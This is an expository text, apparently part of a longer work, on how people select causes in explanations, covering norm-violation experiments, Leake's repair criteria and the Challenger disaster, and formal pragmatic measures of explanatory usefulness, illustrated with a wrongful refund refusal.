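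Güver and Kneer call the green cap rule a silly norm. The powder would have caught fire even if Mark had worn the cap, so imagining that he followed the rule gives no reason to call him the cause. Participants still rated him as more of a cause when he had left it off. Güver and Kneer found the same result in a second story, in which sparks from a builder's saw set fire to rubbish bags that Mark had left outside his building. There, the relevant rule banned leaving things near the entrance, the irrelevant one required blue bags, and the silly one required a sailor's knot.

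Güver and Kneer then showed other participants two versions side by side, one in which Mark broke a rule and one in which he didn't. The table shows how much Mark's rating as a cause rose when he broke a rule, in standard deviations.

| Rule that Mark broke | Festival, one version each | Festival, side by side | Rubbish bags, one version each | Rubbish bags, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the harm | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
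| Sensible but irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | 0.04 (not a rise) | 0.89 | 0.13 |

When participants saw both versions, the silly rules had almost no effect, and more than three-quarters gave Mark identical causal ratings with and without them. This suggests that people do not think such rules matter once they notice them. The effect of the relevant rules shrank but remained large enough to need another explanation. When each participant saw only one version, the rules' effect on causal ratings disappeared once Güver and Kneer controlled for how much participants blamed Mark. That fits Alicke's theory, but participants rated blame and causation in the same sitting, so the statistics alone cannot show that the blame came first.

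A manager can make the same comparison. Before she decides that someone who broke a rule was the cause, she can ask whether she would still think so if he had done exactly the same thing and the rule had not existed.

### Hearing a different question

The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann doubt that the participants are making a causal mistake. On their view, as Güver and Kneer describe it, "Did Mark cause the accident?" can mean either "Did Mark's action lead to the accident?" or "Should Mark answer for it?" Someone who says yes to the second question may still correctly understand the roles of the powder and the cigarette. Justin Sytsma goes further and holds that responsibility is part of what "cause" ordinarily means.

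Samland and Waldmann's reading easily explains the green cap case, since people may hold Mark accountable for foolish reasons. It explains the cases with balls and wires less well, because nobody holds those accountable. Still, it gives the manager a reason to word her question carefully. If she asks her staff "who caused this?", they may tell her who they think is to blame. They are less likely to do that if she asks "What would have had to be different for the customer to get her money?"

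The experiments establish that breaking a norm makes a factor more likely to be named as the cause, even when that factor is an object. They also show that blame can inflate a person's causal rating when the rule they broke had no bearing on the harm. It is still unclear how much of the effect in ordinary cases comes from counterfactuals, from blame or from the wording of the question. The statement "Smith caused it" could therefore come from any of the three, and the corrector can't tell which without asking more.

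### Do people name what is worth changing?

The participants who judged pens, wires and festivals never had to fix anything, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they had picked good targets for a fix. *Looking back to plan ahead* takes a formal approach and proposes that judging what caused past outcomes gradually helps people identify what would bring about similar outcomes in future. Several features of causal judgment suit that purpose. People favour factors that were rare and had a common alternative, and they consider both whether the outcome needed the factor and what the actual circumstances were. If the proposal is right, this way of judging causes is justified over many cases, though it may still mislead someone in any one of them.

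More direct evidence comes from Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I explain*. They varied what a listener wanted and what the listener could do, across twelve conditions, and found that people like to choose explanations that communicate the best intervention. So speakers can adapt to a corrector whose aims and powers they know. (Breaking a norm is not always what makes a factor worth mentioning, either: *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) derives that a speaker should cite the abnormal factor when the outcome needed both, but the normal one when either would have been enough.)

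The choice also depends on whose norms people apply. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* reports that people with different moral views about abortion can disagree about what caused a miscarriage, because they disagree about how abnormal it is to take too little care of a fetus. It adds that anyone building a formal model of this kind can rule out any proposed cause by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal.

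McDonald argues in *Norms in Actual Causation* that this is no reason to think causation itself depends on our norms. The assistant did cause the shortage by taking a pen, if we compare what happened with a case in which only the professor took one. Norms only lead people to focus on a different comparison. McDonald also questions whether the concept of a cause must exist for a purpose. People may have it because they learn about causes from single events, using cues such as contact and timing. If so, having the concept is no evidence that it helps us choose good repairs.

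Her distinction between the facts and the comparison is useful in practice. If the department abolished its rule, people would probably stop calling Smith the cause, but the desk would still run out of pens.

### When the rule-breaker is the wrong target

The pen story shows how singling out one cause can lead to a poor fix. Professors in that department typically take the pens, and the receptionist's reminders haven't stopped them. Someone who concludes that Smith caused the problem will reprimand him or send another reminder, and next week a different professor will take the last pen. A bigger box of pens, or one the receptionist keeps in a drawer, would do more good. Hitchcock and Knobe's own argument from statistical norms counts against targeting Smith, because professors usually break the rule.

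Suppose the shop's manager traces the false date to Tom, who packs the parcels. The shop forbids packers to enter a delivery date before the courier's slip comes back. Tom entered 1 March, the day he sent the goods, because the computer won't print an address label while the delivery field is empty. If he had kept the rule, which is a sensible one, the shop would not have refused the customer, but only because her parcel would still be in the warehouse. If the manager tells Tom to obey the rule, he can either disobey her or stop sending parcels. She needs to change the computer so that it prints labels without a delivery date.

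She could have found this out by asking whether the other packers do the same. If they all do, Kelley's consensus test suggests that the cause is something they share rather than something about Tom. McArthur's students used this kind of information least, so the manager may have to look for it deliberately.

An AI agent can end up in Tom's position if its instructions include both "never leave the delivery date blank" and "never enter a date without a slip". When a slip is missing, it must break one of them, and a developer who reads the log will find a clear violation just before the error. Wording the broken instruction more sternly would only make the agent more likely to break the other one.

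Sometimes the rule that was broken is itself at fault. Suppose the shop bans clerks from phoning couriers, to keep the queue moving. One clerk phones anyway to check a disputed date, and a customer tired of waiting walks out. The lost sale also depended on a busy afternoon and a single open till, but people will tend to name the forbidden call as the cause. Enforcing the ban would shorten the queue, but it would also remove the one check that could have caught the false date of 1 March.

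*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) points out that a norm can guide a judgment about causes only if we can tell who broke it before making that judgment. We can see that Smith broke the rule "professors must not take pens" without knowing what came of it. But to tell who broke the rule "don't cause problems", we would first have to decide who caused the problem. A policy that clerks must not cause wrongful refusals has the same defect. A manager who cites it against the clerk has already assumed that the clerk caused the refusal.

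People can also overlook a breach that does need correcting. Güver and Kneer cite work by Kirfel and Phillips in which people who broke a norm without knowing it did not seem more of a cause than people who kept it. People may therefore not single out a new packer as the cause if he has never heard of the rule about slips. But if the computer already prints labels without a date, the manager has to correct the packer's ignorance of the rule.

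## Which causes should be named to someone who has to make a repair?

The philosopher N. R. Hanson observed in 1961 that experts in different fields would explain the same road death differently, and that all of them could be right. A physician might cite haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder the brakes, and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Leake, who quotes Hanson, tried to work out what each of them would need an explanation to contain. Leake's theory starts from what the person will use the explanation for, whereas norm-based selection starts from what was abnormal about the event.

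His first example is a company that went bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. A local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can lower taxes but can't change how companies are managed. A shareholder in a company in a low-tax state would rather hear about the management, because bad managers could ruin her company too.

Leake doesn't mention that lower taxes would not have saved this company, because its managers would have bankrupted it anyway. By the simplest counterfactual test, neither the taxes nor the management was a cause. The explanation can help the politician only with other companies, ones that are well run but heavily taxed, so an explanation can help prevent future failures without helping to repair the one it explains.

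In Leake's longer example, a company is struggling with high taxes, foreign competition and outdated equipment. Its managers promise no layoffs, but a week later people hear that a fifth of the workers will lose their jobs. Leake lists nine purposes someone might have in explaining this, but doesn't claim the list is complete.

| What the person wants to find | Who might want it | An explanation that would help |
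|---|---|---|
| Grounds for believing the news | Someone who trusted the promise | A newspaper found a secret memo with the timetable |
| The false belief behind the surprise | The same person | The manager he trusted was dishonest |
| Warning signs | A worker who wants to find a new job before the next layoffs | The falling share price forced the company to cut costs |
| Repair points | A politician who wants the workers called back | Taxes made the factory unprofitable |
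| Likely effects | A laid-off worker who could wait or look elsewhere | The company has a temporary surplus of stock |
| Controllable causes | A worker who still has a job | Without a union, the workers had no job security |
| Who contributed | A manager who wants to deflect blame | An outside expert shaped the decision |
| Motives | The owner of another factory | The managers had reasons to prefer layoffs to more advertising |
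| Support for a theory | A business consultant | Demographic trends force layoffs in this industry |

The worker who still has a job could start a union. Leake points out that a union might well prevent future layoffs but probably wouldn't make the company rehire anyone.

Some evidence suggests that people's judgments of explanations depend on their purposes. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, asked 412 people to rate explanations of invented organisms and objects. One was a microorganism whose light-seeking receptors make it rise to the ocean's surface by day, which helps it replenish its oxygen. Some participants expected to make predictions about new specimens from the specimens' internal workings, and others from the specimens' needs. Explanations that cited a mechanism, such as the receptors, averaged 7.44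 out of 9 in the first group and 6.64 in the second. Explanations that cited a function, such as getting oxygen, averaged 6.57 and 7.49. Every participant had read the facts used in these explanations, so the difference came from the task. But the effect was small, and no participant had to repair anything. Someone making a repair shouldn't rely on which explanation sounds best to her.

Leake offers more explicit criteria. He judges each cause named in an explanation along nine dimensions, and different purposes require different combinations of them.

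| Dimension | Question to ask about a cause | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Causal force | Did it bring about the outcome, or is it only a sign of it? | Repair, prevention |
| Predictive power | If it is present, is the outcome likely? | Repair, prediction |
| Repairability | Can this person fix it? | Repair |
| Independence | Will it stay fixed, or will an earlier cause bring it back? | Repair |
| Blockability | Can this person stop it from happening? | Prevention |
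| Timeliness | Does it come early enough for someone to act? | Prediction |
| Knowability | Can this person find out that it is present? | Prediction |
| Distinctiveness | Was it unusual in this situation? | Prediction |
| Desirability | Was the act itself good or bad? | Praise and blame |

### The dropped television

Suppose someone carrying a television trips on uneven steps and drops it. The fall damages the power supply, which burns out a fuse, and the television stops working. The steps, the power supply and the fuse all contributed to the failure, and someone could repair any of them.

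The steps caused the damage, but repairing them would not fix the television. They do not keep it broken, so they fail Leake's test of predictive power. They matter for prevention if someone will carry another television over them. The burned-out fuse keeps the television from working and is easy to replace, but the bad power supply would burn out the new fuse too, so the fuse fails the test of independence. The power supply passes all four repair tests. The fall that damaged it is over and cannot damage it again. The owner therefore needs to hear about both the power supply and the fuse.

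Whether a fault can be repaired depends on who is repairing it. A driver stranded at the roadside can reattach a loose hose but probably can't fix an obscure part of the transmission. It also depends on how specific the explanation is. Leake's earlier paper *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations* notes that "there's something wrong with the engine" would explain any breakdown, but the only repair it suggests is a new engine, which most drivers can't afford.

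The test of independence makes the corrector look further back along the chain of causes, and she could do so indefinitely. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argues that naming the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic rule for when to stop. Leake's tests suggest a rule for repairs, which is to stop at the first cause that the corrector can fix without a remaining fault undoing the repair.

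### Preventing another Challenger

To prevent a failure from happening again, a person needs to know a cause that she can block. Sometimes she can block it permanently. If a burglar came in through an open window, the owner can keep the windows shut. But if that makes the house unbearable in summer, she needs to know when a burglary is likely, so that she can shut them in time. Similarly, a cook who knows that his cake burned because the oven was too hot also needs to know which dishes require a cooler oven. If he turns it down for everything, the dishes that used to come out well will be underdone.

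Leake's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. "The boosters burned through" is a correct explanation, but an engineer who relied on it could predict the next explosion only when it was too late to abort the launch. If she were told "The cold made the seals brittle", she could refuse to launch on a cold day.

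Different people could block different causes. Astronauts said after the accident that they would not fly until NASA had repaired the shuttles. Those in charge of launches could change when and where they took place. Engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and some people suggested moving launches to Hawaii. NASA also installed heaters on the launch pad. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, redesigned them with better seals. Some people wanted NASA to inspect the seals on delivery, but it decided against this because taking the boosters apart might introduce new defects.

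The booster's design had given trouble on earlier launches. Leake says it had not, and so treats the design as routine and the cold as the distinctive cause. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found signs of heat damage to the O-rings after four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, and after every launch below that temperature. It blamed a faulty joint design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, the dimensions of the parts and the effects of reusing them. The cold was a good warning sign, but a rule against launching in cold weather would have left the faulty joint in use on warm days. Looking for what was unusual about a failure can lead someone making a repair to overlook a fault that is always there.

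Someone who can block a cause must also know that she should. According to the Presidential Commission, those who decided to launch Challenger did not know about the recent O-ring problems, or that Morton Thiokol had at first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. They could find out how cold it was, but they did not know how the cold could affect the seals, and the people who did know had not told them.

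Like the fuse in the television, the joint had to be replaced, but new seals did not solve everything. According to the Presidential Commission, managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. Whatever had allowed them to accept this known defect could allow them to accept another. Seventeen years later another shuttle, *Columbia*, was lost after a piece of insulating foam struck it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that practices from the time of *Challenger* had returned by then, including schedule pressure and too little concern when equipment behaved unexpectedly. The Board also criticised investigations that stop at a technical flaw and an individual's error, because people then fix those two things and believe they have solved the problem.

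### What Leake's program did

Leake put his tests into ACCEPTER, a program that processed simple news stories and checked them for conflicts with its stored expectations. When it found a conflict, it offered possible explanations from a library. The user picked one and told the program what the explanation was for. ACCEPTER then traced the explanation's chain of causes, looking for any that passed the tests for that purpose.

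In one example, Audi has recalled a car. One explanation is that a supplier with poor quality control built it. Another is that the transmissions are flawed and Audi's own quality control department doesn't check them. Both could be true. When the purpose was repair, ACCEPTER rejected the first explanation because it had no stored plan for repairing a production contract or a lack of quality control. It accepted the second because, although it had no plan for mending a transmission, it had a general plan for replacing a faulty component. When the purpose in a similar story was to predict defects, it accepted poor quality control as an explanation.

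For *Challenger*, ACCEPTER had to judge whether an explanation would help an astronaut prevent another explosion. It took the following steps:

1. The launch led to the explosion, so stopping the launch would have prevented it.
2. Astronauts take part voluntarily, so an astronaut could have stopped the launch by refusing to fly.
3. The launch came minutes before the explosion, so the astronaut would have needed at least that much warning.
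4. The cold gave enough warning, and it was also unusual, predictive and possible to detect.

The second step is a crude rule. It assumes that anyone who takes part in an event voluntarily can probably stop it, which may not be true of an astronaut who has a replacement.

ACCEPTER handled only about 20 stories and 30 explanations, and its judgments depended on hand-coded knowledge. For example, it classed a racehorse's heart defect as detectable because its memory linked heart conditions to electrocardiograms, but that memory contained nothing about how to perform one. It gave yes-or-no answers, although Leake accepts that all nine dimensions are matters of degree. The user also had to supply the purpose, whereas a person explaining a decision often has to work out what the other person wants to do. Leake left this problem to future research. He demonstrated the program on examples and did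 not test whether people made better repairs with the explanations it accepted.

### One refund, three correctors

In the refund case, Tom, the packer, typed in the false date because the shop's software would not print a label without a date.

The manager should be told that the record gives the date as 1 March, because correcting the date would change the decision and she has the authority to do it. Until someone corrects it, the shop will refuse the customer every time she asks. The correction should last, because Tom typed the date once and has no reason to type it again for this order. But if the shop's computer copied the warehouse's records over its own every night, the false date would be back by morning, so the manager would also need to know about the copying.

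Leake's four repair tests don't settle the matter, though, because the manager could raise the 30-day limit, so it passes them too. Leake adds in the same paper that a repair point should be unusual compared with the device's normal state. This rules out the limit, since 30 days is what the shop intends. But this test works only if the normal state is good, which was not true of the joint on *Challenger*.

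The manager can't rewrite the software, but to prevent more wrongful refusals she can tell her clerks to check the courier's slip whenever the delivery and dispatch dates are the same. Matching dates are a good warning sign by all of Leake's criteria for prediction, because few parcels arrive on the day they leave and a clerk can see both dates before he decides.

The customer can't edit the record, but she can learn which fact to dispute, and how, from an explanation such as "Our record shows that your parcel arrived on 1 March, but we will accept a courier's slip that shows a later date." If the explanation stops after "1 March", she knows what is wrong but may not know how to get it corrected.

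The developer who maintains the software needs to know about the label requirement, because she can remove it. If she hears only that this customer's date is wrong, she may correct that record without preventing the same error for the next parcel. But if she changes only the software, the customer still has no refund, because the order record still has the old date.

### Why not tell everyone everything?

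Leake argues that we can't give all three people one complete explanation and let them take what they need, because real events have too many causes. The bankruptcy depended on rival products, consumer demand, the company's cash reserves and the bankruptcy laws, among countless other things. People also often manage without a complete explanation. The buyer of a used car may notice that it often fails to start on cold days. It sometimes does start in the cold, so something else must be involved, but she can keep the car in the garage on cold nights without knowing what that is. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, similarly reject a single standard of intelligibility for AI systems, because people with different goals need different kinds.

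Still, whoever selects the causes may misjudge what the listener can do. Leake himself says that rain may seem beyond the control of people planning a picnic, yet they could hold it in the dry season. A shop that sees its customers only as people who can send in slips might ask for one without mentioning that its own record could be wrong. The customer would get her refund, but she might never learn that she had been correcting the shop's mistake. A short explanation is less risky when the listener can ask for more, which requires someone to have kept the fuller record.

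### The car that hates expensive petrol

If a good explanation is one that serves a purpose, a useful lie might seem to qualify. In an example Leake takes from the film *Breaking Away*, a used-car salesman is taking a buyer for a test drive when he brakes suddenly, and the engine dies and he can't restart it. He tells the buyer that he must have put in expensive petrol by mistake, and that the car runs badly on it. He knows this is false, but it blames his own mistake instead of the car and suggests that the car is cheap to run.

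The seller's false explanation helps him sell the car, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants a car that starts. A false cause fails the test of causal force for anyone making a repair, because changing it won't change the outcome. So an explanation normally has to be true to serve the purpose of the person making the correction.

But the buyer can't use Leake's list to tell that the explanation is false. If expensive petrol really did stop this engine, the petrol would pass every repair test. It would keep the car from starting, the owner could drain it from the tank, and it would not return unless someone repeated the mistake. ACCEPTER had the same weakness. It could check whether an explanation was plausible given the contents of its memory, but not whether it was true. When the user suggested that Russia had sabotaged *Challenger*, the program flagged the explanation as implausible because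 Russia would not risk a dangerous confrontation with the United States. It rated Libya a more reasonable suspect. The Presidential Commission found no evidence of sabotage by anyone.

Leake's tests help a corrector choose among true explanations, so she has to check separately that an explanation is true. The buyer could do that by asking the salesman to drain the tank, put in cheap petrol and turn the key.

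## How can an explanation's usefulness to its listener be measured?

Leake's tests separate causes that suit a purpose from those that don't, but they don't measure how much more useful one answer is to a manager than another. To measure that, we have to specify how the causes relate to one another, what the listener believes before she hears the answer, and what she can do afterwards.

### Causes as equations

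Alice comes back from a work trip to Rome with a tan, and her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned. Three factors matter: whether she was in Rome (A), whether it was sunny there (B) and whether she went to a tanning salon (C). Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Whether she is tanned (E) then follows from an equation:

E = 1 if (A = 1 and B = 1) or C = 1; otherwise E = 0

This is a small **structural causal model**. The story comes from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, which defines such a model as (U, V, f, P). U contains background variables, whose values come from outside the model. V contains the variables the model accounts for, here A, B, C and E. The functions f give each variable in V an equation, and P gives the probabilities of the background values. In this example A, B and C copy background values, so only E has an interesting equation.

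An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Setting A (Alice's salon visit) to 0 makes E (her tan) 0, so she would have no tan if she had never gone. But setting E to 0, say with a bleaching cream, leaves A at 1, because A's equation doesn't include E. The equations therefore run in one direction, as everyday explanations do. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, remark that a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and that it would sound awkward to explain the height by the shadow.

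Suppose Alice got a tan after visiting both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. If she had skipped only one of them, she would still have a tan, so by the simplest counterfactual test neither caused it. Users of these models therefore test one factor while supposing that another is changed. If we suppose Alice didn't go to Rome, her tan depends on the salon visit, so that visit counts as an **actual cause**. The trip also counts as one, because her tan depends on it if we suppose she didn't go to the salon. On this test, both the high taxes and the bad management were causes of Leake's bankruptcy.

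### What the listener doesn't know yet

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to the situations that the listener still considers possible. A stated fact explains an outcome to her if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every situation she considers possible.
2. In every one of those situations where the stated fact is true, it is enough to count as a cause of the outcome.
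3. No part of it is superfluous.
4. As far as she knows, it could be true and it could be false.

Bob can see that Alice is tanned, which leaves five possible combinations of whether she went to Rome, whether it was sunny there and whether she used a tanning salon. "I was in Rome" fails the second condition because, for all Bob knows, it rained there and the tan came from a salon. "I was in Rome and it was sunny" meets the condition. Halpern and Pearl call the shorter answer a partial explanation, and measure its goodness by the probability that the stated fact is a cause, given that it is true. If Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny in Rome, given that Alice went there and is tanned, the goodness is 0.9.

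One example shows why the second condition matters to someone who has to act. Two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and it takes both matches to burn it down. Naming one arsonist doesn't explain the fire under this definition, and the listener would still have to look for the other.

The fourth condition, that the stated fact be uncertain to the listener, is harder to defend. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, describe a house that burns down after a dry spell. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that it hadn't rained, but he doesn't know whether either of these can cause a fire. "It had a thatched roof" would be a good answer even though he already knew about the roof. Halpern and Pearl do allow an explanation to include causal information. For instance, someone who knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos may need to hear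 how asbestos is connected to lung cancer. But even their general definition keeps this requirement.

The definition has a bigger gap for someone trying to correct the agent's decisions, because it doesn't account for what the listener can do. An answer would score the same for a manager who can edit the record and a customer who can't, as long as both held the same beliefs beforehand.

### From beliefs to choices

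Harding and colleagues add the listener's choices and a speaker who anticipates them. Below, w is a situation the listener considers possible and m is the speaker's message. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

**The literal listener** takes the message at its word. "E because A" is true only where A is an actual cause of E, so he drops every other situation:

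P₀(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) if m is true in w, and 0 if it is not

When Alice says "because I was in Rome", only two of the five situations Bob was considering remain possible. It was sunny in both, so he also learns that it was sunny, although she never mentioned the weather.

**The decision problem** is a list of actions the listener could take, with a reward R(a, w) for taking action a in situation w. He leans towards whatever has the highest expected reward:

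π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of a after hearing m)

The number β measures how reliably the listener picks the best option. When β is 0, the listener chooses at random, and when β is very large, the listener almost always picks the best one.

**The speaker** knows the real situation, w*, and works out how well the literal listener would do there after each message she might send:

U(m) = sum over all actions of π₀(a | m) × R(a, w*)

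She then chooses a message with probability proportional to exp(β′ × [U(m) − Cost(m)]), where Cost(m) covers the effort of saying and understanding the message, and β′ plays the same role for her as β does for him.

**The pragmatic listener** also considers why she said this and not something else:

P(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × probability that the speaker would choose m in w

**Goodness** is the difference the explanation makes to him:

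Goodness(m) = his expected reward in w* after m − his expected reward in w* without it

A negative result means that he would have done better with no explanation.

That can happen even when the explanation is true. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Bob wonders whether to replace his own thatched roof after the neighbour's fire. Keeping it is worth −1 if thatch causes fires and +1 if it doesn't, while replacing it is worth 0 either way. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. In fact a fire needs both, so "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out exactly one of his four possibilities.

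If β is 1 and Bob is a literal listener, he replaces the roof with probability 0.62 if he has heard nothing. The probability rises to 0.73 if he hears about the thatch, but falls to 0.58 if he hears about the drought. The statement about drought is true, but it rules out the possibility that only thatch matters, so Bob thinks it more likely that thatch is harmless.

### Which virtues the account derives

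Philosophers have long listed the qualities of a good explanation, and earlier formal accounts wrote some of them into the definition. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* sets out to derive five of them from goodness alone. The roof example illustrates one, that an explanation should suit the listener's interests. In Hanson's example of a road death, the physician cites haemorrhage and the barrister cites negligence. The roof example suggests that the right explanation there depends on the listener rather than the speaker's profession. If a court asked a physician who had witnessed the crash whether the driver was distracted, it would not help for her to describe the victim's internal injuries.

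A good explanation also takes into account what the listener already knows. Usually it should name a cause the listener doesn't know, since naming a known one wouldn't change any of their choices. But naming a known cause can help when it lets the listener rule out another. Suppose Bob forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and today he arrives late to meet Charlie and finds him cross. Bob is going to apologise for being late and wonders whether to bring up the birthday too. Alice, who has time to name only one cause, tells him Charlie is cross "because you were late". Bob already knew that, but he can infer that the birthday didn't matter, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had.

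The manager should be wary of drawing the same inference from the clerk's silence. The inference works because the account assumes that the speaker knows the whole situation and wants only to help. The clerk doesn't know that the date is false or how it got into the record, so if he doesn't mention another fault, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

The preference for short and simple explanations comes from the cost term. If two roommates drank Bob's milk and he wants to confront the culprits, Alice should name both, unless the longer answer takes more effort than it is worth. The right level of detail depends on the choice the listener faces. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it's red" is a more useful explanation for someone buying additional targets than "because it's scarlet", which might lead him to rule out crimson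 ones.

The remaining virtue of a good explanation is that it names a cause that would still make a difference if other circumstances changed. This matters most when the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do, but that problem doesn't arise in the refund example.

### The refund in numbers

Suppose the manager knows that the refusal was wrong and had exactly one cause. She assigns a probability of 0.5 to a wrong date in the record, 0.3 to an outdated time limit on the clerk's instruction sheet, and 0.2 to the clerk's mistaken belief that the shop excludes this item from returns. She has time for one repair, which is worth 1 if it fixes the cause and 0 otherwise.

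With no explanation, her best choice is to correct the record, which is worth 0.5. "I follow the policy" fits all three faults, so the value stays at 0.5. "The return window had closed" fits the first two but not the third, so the probability that the record is wrong rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, and the value of correcting it rises to the same figure. "The record gives 1 March as the delivery date" raises the value to 1, because she has the courier's slip for 21 March and can tell that the record is wrong.

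This simplified measure uses the manager's own estimate of her chances, whereas the goodness formula scores her choice against what is really wrong. Here the record is wrong, and she would have corrected it anyway. So if she always picks the most likely repair and believes the clerk, none of his answers improves the result, and the formula scores them all 0. "The return window had closed" made her more confident but didn't change what she did. If the sheet had been wrong instead, she would still have corrected the record after hearing that answer.

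An average over the three possible faults is more informative, particularly when a shop is deciding, before anything has gone wrong, what kind of explanation to require from an AI agent. If the agent always named the exact item it relied on, the manager's chance of making the right repair would rise from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.7 if the agent said only whether that item was a deadline or an exclusion.

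Repairs also differ in cost. Suppose that correcting a record costs 0.4 because head office has to unlock it, replacing the instruction sheets costs 0.3, and speaking to the clerk costs 0.05. Each figure in the table is the probability that the repair is the right one, minus its cost.

| Repair | No explanation | "The return window had closed" | "The record gives 1 March" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the record | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
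| Replace the instruction sheet | 0.00 | 0.075 | −0.30 |
| Put the clerk right | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With no explanation, the manager now tries the easier repair first and talks to the clerk. The vague answer, "The return window had closed," leads her to correct the record instead. Since the record is wrong, this answer turns a loss of 0.05 into a gain of 0.6, as the precise answer does. But if the sheet had been wrong, the same true answer would have led her to make a useless correction and lose 0.4, instead of the 0.05 she would have lost without it.

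### When the speaker doesn't know the listener's options

All these calculations assume a list of the manager's possible actions. A speaker who is unsure which decision the listener faces can consider several and weight each by its probability. For example, the clerk might think it 70% likely that the manager only wants to settle this complaint and 30% likely that she wants to stop false dates altogether. The clerk could then choose an answer that does well on the weighted total.

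For a listener who can't even make a list, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* proposes an all-purpose substitute, the **manipulation game**. The listener picks one factor to change, and his score is the probability, over all the circumstances that might arise, that changing it would change the outcome. Suppose one house in ten has a thatched roof, six summers in ten are dry, and a fire needs both thatch and drought. Changing the roof matters only in dry summers, so it scores 0.6, while changing the weather matters only for thatched houses, so it scores 0.1. The speaker should therefore name the thatch, the rarer factor. If either factor is enough for a fire, the roof scores 0.4 and the weather 0.9, so she should name the drought. The game reproduces the pattern that psychologists find, including people's habit of naming the unusual factor when the outcome needed both, as in the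 example of the professor's pen.

The game lets the listener alter any factor in the model, so an explanation can do well in the game by naming a factor she can't change in reality, such as the weather or, if she is a customer, the shop's records.

An experiment by Kirfel and colleagues shows that an explanation's usefulness can depend on exactly what the listener is able to do. In it, 590 people played a game with two switches, a blue one that came on 80% of the time and an orange one that came on 20% of the time. In one version, the team lost a point whenever both came on. After such a loss, a teammate who didn't know the percentages asked why they had lost, and would then press a button to make one switch less likely to come on. For some players, the button lowered a switch's chance by 20 percentage points, so the chance of avoiding a loss in the next round would be 100% if the teammate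 pressed it for orange and 88% for blue. For others, the button set the switch's chance to 10%, so the chance of avoiding a loss would be 92% for orange and 98% for blue. "Because the orange switch came on" was therefore the more useful answer with the first button, and "because the blue switch came on" was more useful with the second, even though the lost round was the same.

People followed this logic imperfectly. A model in which players choose a switch for themselves by its expected reward correlated at 0.87 with their choices. A model in which they name the switch their teammate should change correlated at only 0.61 with their explanations. Some of the gap may exist because players wanted to be accurate, since both switches did cause the loss and players could answer that both explanations were equally good.

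A clerk can simply ask the manager what she is able to change. Whoever writes the shop's standard refusal letter has to guess.

Guessing is harder still when the listener has never thought of the fault. The account assumes that she knows which variables exist and is unsure only about their values and how they are connected. Harding and colleagues admit that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener didn't know about. If the computer had swapped two customers' orders, none of the manager's three probabilities would have covered that mistake, so the calculation could not have measured how much she would gain from hearing about it.

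### A test with hidden treasure

The formulas imply that we can judge an explanation by letting someone act on it. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, tried this with directions to a hidden treasure. Fifty people each saw 24 complete maps of a "dungeon" and wrote a message for every map to guide a partner who would see only nearby squares. The 1,200 messages averaged 21 words.

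A language model then translated each message into guidance on which moves to prefer and which places to aim for, and a simulated explorer with the partner's limited view followed it. When the guidance failed, the explorer went back to the message for a new translation. Over repeated attempts, the message earned a score:

Utility = −a × (average number of translations needed) − b × (length of the shortest successful path) + c × (share of attempts that reached the treasure)

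The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. Zhou and colleagues used the scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad message for every map. Fifty new participants rated how helpful the messages were, 50 others looked for the treasure with no message, and 150 looked for it with one message per map.

A message shortened the search by about 7.7 steps on average. Each increase in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, saved about 3.7 more steps, though the savings varied from map to map. Ratings also rose by about 18 points per quality level. The score predicted ratings far better than message length did, so people were not just rewarding brevity.

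Partners took 25 steps on average when messages told them what to do, compared with 34 when messages only indicated where the treasure was. On hard maps, however, raters liked instructions alone somewhat less, while they still liked instructions combined with a landmark or a general direction. A list of moves such as "up three, right two, down four" doesn't help after a wrong turn. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a person who has gone wrong can use a landmark to work out where she is and make a new plan.

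The raters and the simulated explorer sometimes disagreed. Fifteen messages got high ratings but often failed in the simulation. They averaged 35 words, and 60% of them counted out steps. Another 19, averaging 17 words, worked well in the simulation but got lower ratings. Zhou and colleagues think the raters took the long messages as a sign of care. The raters may still have been right, since a person might be able to follow directions that confused the language model. But the raters could see the whole map, unlike the people who had to use the messages.

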